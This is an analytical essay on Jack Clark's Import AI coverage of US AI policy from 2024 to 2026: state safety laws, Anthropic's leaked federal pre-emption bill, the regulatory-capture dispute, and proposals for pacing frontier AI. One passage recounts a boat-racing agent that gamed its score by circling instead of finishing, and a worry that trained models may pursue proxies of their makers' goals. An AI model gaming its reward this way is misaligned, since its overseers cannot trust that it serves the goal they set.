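In issue 365, Clark reported the launch of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington group set up to fight what it saw as reckless AI regulation. He said it existed because safety advocates had lobbied for licences and other ideas that people saw as overreach. The next week he covered a congressional hearing where three of the four witnesses attacked Biden's order, partly for using a law about wartime production to make companies report large training runs. Clark agreed that making such policy was Congress's job, but said the critics ignored how little Congress could pass. In issue 371 he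 recommended an interview with Brian Chau, one of the alliance's founders, who thought many safety policies would do more harm than good. Clark called the discussion valuable because it showed how informed people could reach different views from the same technical facts, but didn't say whether he agreed with Chau.

Clark came closest to taking a position on a bill like SB 1047 in his essay on GPT-2 in issue 375. He defended government monitoring but also wrote that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments rarely give back a power once they have it. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences, a worldwide halt and new government bodies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. He also objected to safety oversight without measured risks or well-developed accounts of how the harm would happen. Weeks later, Anthropic asked California to drop the Frontier Model Division.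 Clark's doubts seem consistent with that request, though he did not connect the two in print.

In *Import AI 377*, Clark covered an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing AI safety organisation, that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Clark had rejected a halt two issues before, but he congratulated MIRI on stating its position plainly. He said he was often confused or unsure in public on purpose, partly in reaction to overconfident people in AI policy, and promised to write a "similarly blunt and clear position" of his own. SB 1047 would have been a good subject for it, because the bill had a real chance of passing and his company had a detailed view of it.

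The omission is hardest to excuse in issue 381, published shortly after Anthropic's July letter. Clark explained there that Prime Intellect's software would undermine "know your customer" rules, because a developer could rent several small clusters from different providers instead of one large one. He did not tell readers that SB 1047, a bill in his company's home state, contained such a rule, or that his company, Anthropic, had just asked California to delete it.

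## State laws, federal pre-emption and the pace of AI, 2025–2026

In April 2025, seven months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Clark opened issue 410 with an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" (eschatology is the theology of the end of the world). The essay tries to explain why officials do so little about warnings that AI could end the world by looking at the political drawbacks of each policy for the politician who chooses it. Over the next year and a half, American politicians often debated two of the options he described, new laws and voluntary commitments, and Anthropic had a part in both.

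### What action costs an official

In Clark's account, the official's staff have to spend time learning about AI before the official makes any choice, and they are already busy with constituents' medical problems and jobs. The experts they consult disagree. Some say the technology is mostly hype, some say it matters but the government should leave it alone, and some say it will probably kill everyone.

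Each of the four options (export controls, new government bodies, voluntary commitments and legislation) makes enemies. If the official restricts chip exports, the same experts will complain that the controls are too weak, too strong or bad for democracy. Clark compares bargaining over voluntary commitments to negotiating a trade deal with a superintelligence, because officials are so outmatched. At best, an official who does all four will prevent or delay a disaster that most people had never heard of, and will struggle to prove it.

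This is a good explanation of why governments take small steps. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, a forum post recommending the essay, drew the same lesson: officials get little reliable feedback on what they do about AI, so their measures look far too small to people who fear extinction. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a simpler reason on his website: for years AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and even willing officials would have had trouble designing good policies for effects that had not yet appeared. If he is right, evidence should make action easier, but on Clark's account it will help only when enough voters and colleagues accept it to make acting less politically risky.

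Clark describes the downsides of acting but not of doing nothing, and he does not compare what the four options would achieve. An official with enough political capital for only one could not tell from the essay which to choose. He also says that companies will try to bend a law to their advantage but does not explain how to spot this, a question that arose about his own company within months.

### State laws and who may override them

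In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, proposed during negotiations over President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". The White House argued that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt". After the moratorium failed to become law, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025.

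SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe them:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
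- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws mainly require companies to disclose information. Publishing a framework takes little extra work for a company that already has one, as Anthropic did. The Illinois audits are a bigger step, because without them the public largely has to trust the company's account of whether it follows its own framework.

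Clark gave none of these laws an item in *Import AI* issues 457, 467, 468, 471 to 480, or 482. Most of those issues date from August 2026 or later, long after California passed SB 53, so they don't show how he covered that law at the time. But the first of these later issues came out just after Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. The same issues have no item on the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, though one would more naturally have appeared in June.

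Clark does favour rules of this kind. In issue 456, he summarised a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI called "radical optionality". The institute wants governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the information, staff and legal powers they might need in a crisis. Its recommendations include published information about AI systems, reports to a government agency, audits of both, and protection for whistleblowers. Clark agreed with every recommendation and said he had advocated many of them in recent years. He did not mention that California already had a law requiring several of these measures, or that Anthropic had endorsed it.

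Clark disagreed with the researchers on one point. They argued that such powers were too modest to invite much abuse, but he answered that a motivated government can usually find a way to use a power more forcefully than its drafters imagined. He had the same worry in 2024, when he called policy a ratchet. This worry could support either state laws, which spread power among several governments, or one narrow federal law that the states cannot add to. He did not say which he preferred.

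Critics have alleged that Clark had already made his choice by December 2024, when they say he lobbied Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, for federal pre-emption. Their evidence is thin, and the claim should carry little weight without more. Even if it is true, it would not mean that he wanted the moratorium. A federal law can replace state rules with its own, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws whether or not Congress passed anything else.

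On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the bill would have pre-empted some state laws. It would have let people evaluate models without a licence and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

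A company can consistently oppose a bare moratorium and support a federal standard that replaces state laws. But whether the exchange is good depends on which laws disappear and how strong the replacement is, so imprecise wording in that clause is a serious fault. The court test also looks weak, because officials would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, probably with evidence that the developer understood much better than they did. The test does fit Anthropic's 2024 request that California limit enforcement before any harm had happened.

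The day after Politico published the bill, Clark said in his Bangkok lecture that the world would need "unusual and serious rules for this technology and the companies building it". He did not mention the bill in the published text of the lecture or in his introduction for subscribers, and it does not appear in issues 478 to 480 or 482. By then he no longer ran Anthropic's policy team, so the bill may not have been his work. Still, he is a co-founder of the company and had just called for serious rules, and readers could have learned from the company's draft which rules it was proposing.

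Clark was more willing to discuss the voluntary commitments that the Trump administration had announced with several AI companies. In issue 475, he named Anthropic as one of those companies and reported a poll of 2,498 people by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, in which 61% of respondents and 53% of Trump voters said the agreement was "not enough". He described the gap between voters and Washington as unstable, and asked what would happen when it "boils over". The poll is decent evidence that people want more than promises, but it does not show which rules they want or whether those rules would work. Three issues earlier, Clark had quoted the same organisation's warning that a popular policy may not be effective.

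### The charge of regulatory capture

On 13 October 2025, a month after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*, a speech he had given at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. He began with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that when people turn on the light with AI, they find "a real and mysterious creature" instead.

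Clark was afraid partly because of what he had seen at work. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was an AI system. Claude Code and similar tools were beginning to write parts of the software used to build later models. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which he and Amodei watched an AI system play a boat-racing game. It had learned to maximise its score, so it drove in circles, hitting the same target and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark said a language model trained to be helpful poses the same problem, because its makers may reward something slightly different from what they want.

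The policy he asked for was much milder than his imagery. He wanted companies to listen to workers, social groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to release information. He wanted people worried about jobs to demand economic data, those worried about children's mental health to demand monitoring and data, and those worried about misaligned systems to demand details of the misalignment. He did not name SB 53 or any other bill, but he said that a crisis would surely come and that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things".

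David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, answered on X that Anthropic had "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

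Outside commentators saw weaknesses on both sides. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster. Axios noted that Sacks and some of his colleagues came from Silicon Valley money, and that Anthropic was raising and spending billions on the technology it said people should fear. But hypocrisy is a poor test here, because a self-interested company can still support a good law.

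RAISE exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, and SB 53 targets large developers, so neither does much to keep a small start-up from competing with Anthropic. Anthropic also was not the main cause of the state laws. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 without the company, which spent the summer of 2024 asking him to weaken the bill.

Clark's history also makes it hard to believe that he invented the fear for commercial reasons. He had been asking governments to monitor AI since his days at OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist when the boat caught fire. His speech is certainly meant to frighten, and it offered little evidence that an outsider could check. But he asked mostly for disclosure, which would help outsiders find out whether he was exaggerating.

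Safety advocates make a stronger version of the charge, accusing Anthropic of weakening rules, first in SB 1047 and then in its own federal draft. In 2024 it asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, and in 2026 it proposed a bill that would make it difficult to block a model and would override some state laws. Those changes would benefit every large developer, including Anthropic. They may also be sensible policy, and the reasons the company gave for its 2024 requests were not only about its own interests. Its record looks like that of a company that wants moderate rules it can accept. Calling this capture is an exaggeration while legislators remain free to refuse, but the rules Anthropic prefers are not necessarily the ones the danger requires.

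After leaving his White House job, Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August. His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's claim is second-hand. If true, it would be more worrying as a sign of ambition than as evidence about any particular law.

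### From halting AI to pacing it

Import AI gave much more coverage to slowing AI down than to the state laws. In July 2025, Clark (2025) opened *Import AI 421* with a paper by researchers at MIRI, the institute that wants to shut down frontier development worldwide. The paper describes the technical tools that governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. It seems to be *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which proposes that governments build the ability to coordinate a halt before they decide whether to use it. Clark warned readers about MIRI's outlook by giving the title of its leaders' forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

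A year later, people running the leading laboratories were asking for something similar. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement. They included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories feared that once AI could automate AI research, progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such work. They did not promise to slow down themselves, saying that competition made it too hard for one company or country to do so alone.

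Clark called this "a giant collective action problem", a phrase that also appeared in the title of an interview he gave in September. Each company might prefer that everybody slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind without removing the danger. He thought society might need time to adapt to each new level of machine intelligence, and that some levels might be too dangerous to reach for now. In 2024 he had objected to proposals for a worldwide halt. Pacing is milder than a halt, but his view had still changed. He did not say whether he had signed the statement.

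He covered the theory behind the problem in the next issue. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarised *Racing to Ruin*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, who model two firms developing a dangerous technology. Every advance raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits for good. Neither firm knows whether its rival is rational, meaning that it would stop on learning that the other had stopped, or would carry on regardless. The outcome depends on trust:

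- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, with probability one.
- At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and either outcome is stable.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Transparency helps because the firms always stop eventually when monitoring is precise enough. But with faster news about its rival, a firm also loses less by waiting until the rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither goes first. So at intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can make an early stop impossible, while much more can make it possible again.

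Clark concluded from this that companies need to share information about their AI development and that others need tools to verify it, as in nuclear arms control. The conclusion is reasonable, but the model is a narrow basis for it. The model has two firms, while the real race has several companies and at least two governments. Its firms also know exactly how dangerous each advance is, which nobody in AI does. Clark reported the paper's awkward finding about partial transparency fairly, but left it out of his conclusion. That finding matters for laws like SB 53, because a rival can learn from a published safety framework what a company has promised, but not whether the company has stopped training.

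In the same issue, Clark recommended 23 proposals from IFP, a think tank, for dealing with AI that automates AI research. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake. The proposals include more transparency about such research, technology to verify agreements, and preparation for international cooperation. One group would extend America's lead over other countries, to give it more time to manage the risks. That could work, but a rival may respond by speeding up, which Clark did not discuss.

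The most practical treatment came in issue 473, where Clark covered a research agenda by academics and independent researchers on pacing AI. They separate resources that only one user can have at a time, such as chips and researchers' hours, from those that anyone can copy, such as model weights and algorithms. Governments can monitor, tax or redirect the first kind, but the second is extremely hard to control once it has spread. The researchers also ask who would decide when to intervene, who would check compliance, and how anyone would know when to stop.

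They acknowledge that slowing AI would delay medical advances and might concentrate power. Chips would keep getting cheaper during a slowdown, so developers could leap ahead when it ended. Intervening too early could waste effort that better AI tools would later save, and a bad regime might be hard to remove, as they think happened with nuclear power. But a slowdown would also give people time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it might keep governments from handing military decisions to machines merely because their rivals had.

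Clark agreed with the researchers that some kind of pacing will happen, and said the choice was between scalpels and blunderbusses, meaning precise tools and crude ones. He argued for this only briefly, saying that the technology is too powerful and the politics too messy for anything else. Five issues earlier, he had covered a model in which distrustful firms never stop. The case for research on precise tools does not depend on his prediction, because they would be worth having even if nobody were certain to use them.

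By October he thought there was less time to develop them. In issue 476 he wrote that AI systems were more likely to become able to improve themselves without human help in 2027 than in 2028, the year he had expected. In the Bangkok lecture two weeks later he asked the world to go "slowly and deliberately" on the technology, and said that companies like Anthropic would probably need rules on how closely people must supervise AI that does AI research. He also urged governments to build laboratories, robots and computing capacity as fast as they could to take advantage of AI. A country could follow both pieces of advice by slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up useful applications, but, as he had told the audience, the same general-purpose models serve both purposes. He did not say who should set the pace, or what Anthropic would do if its competitors refused to slow down.
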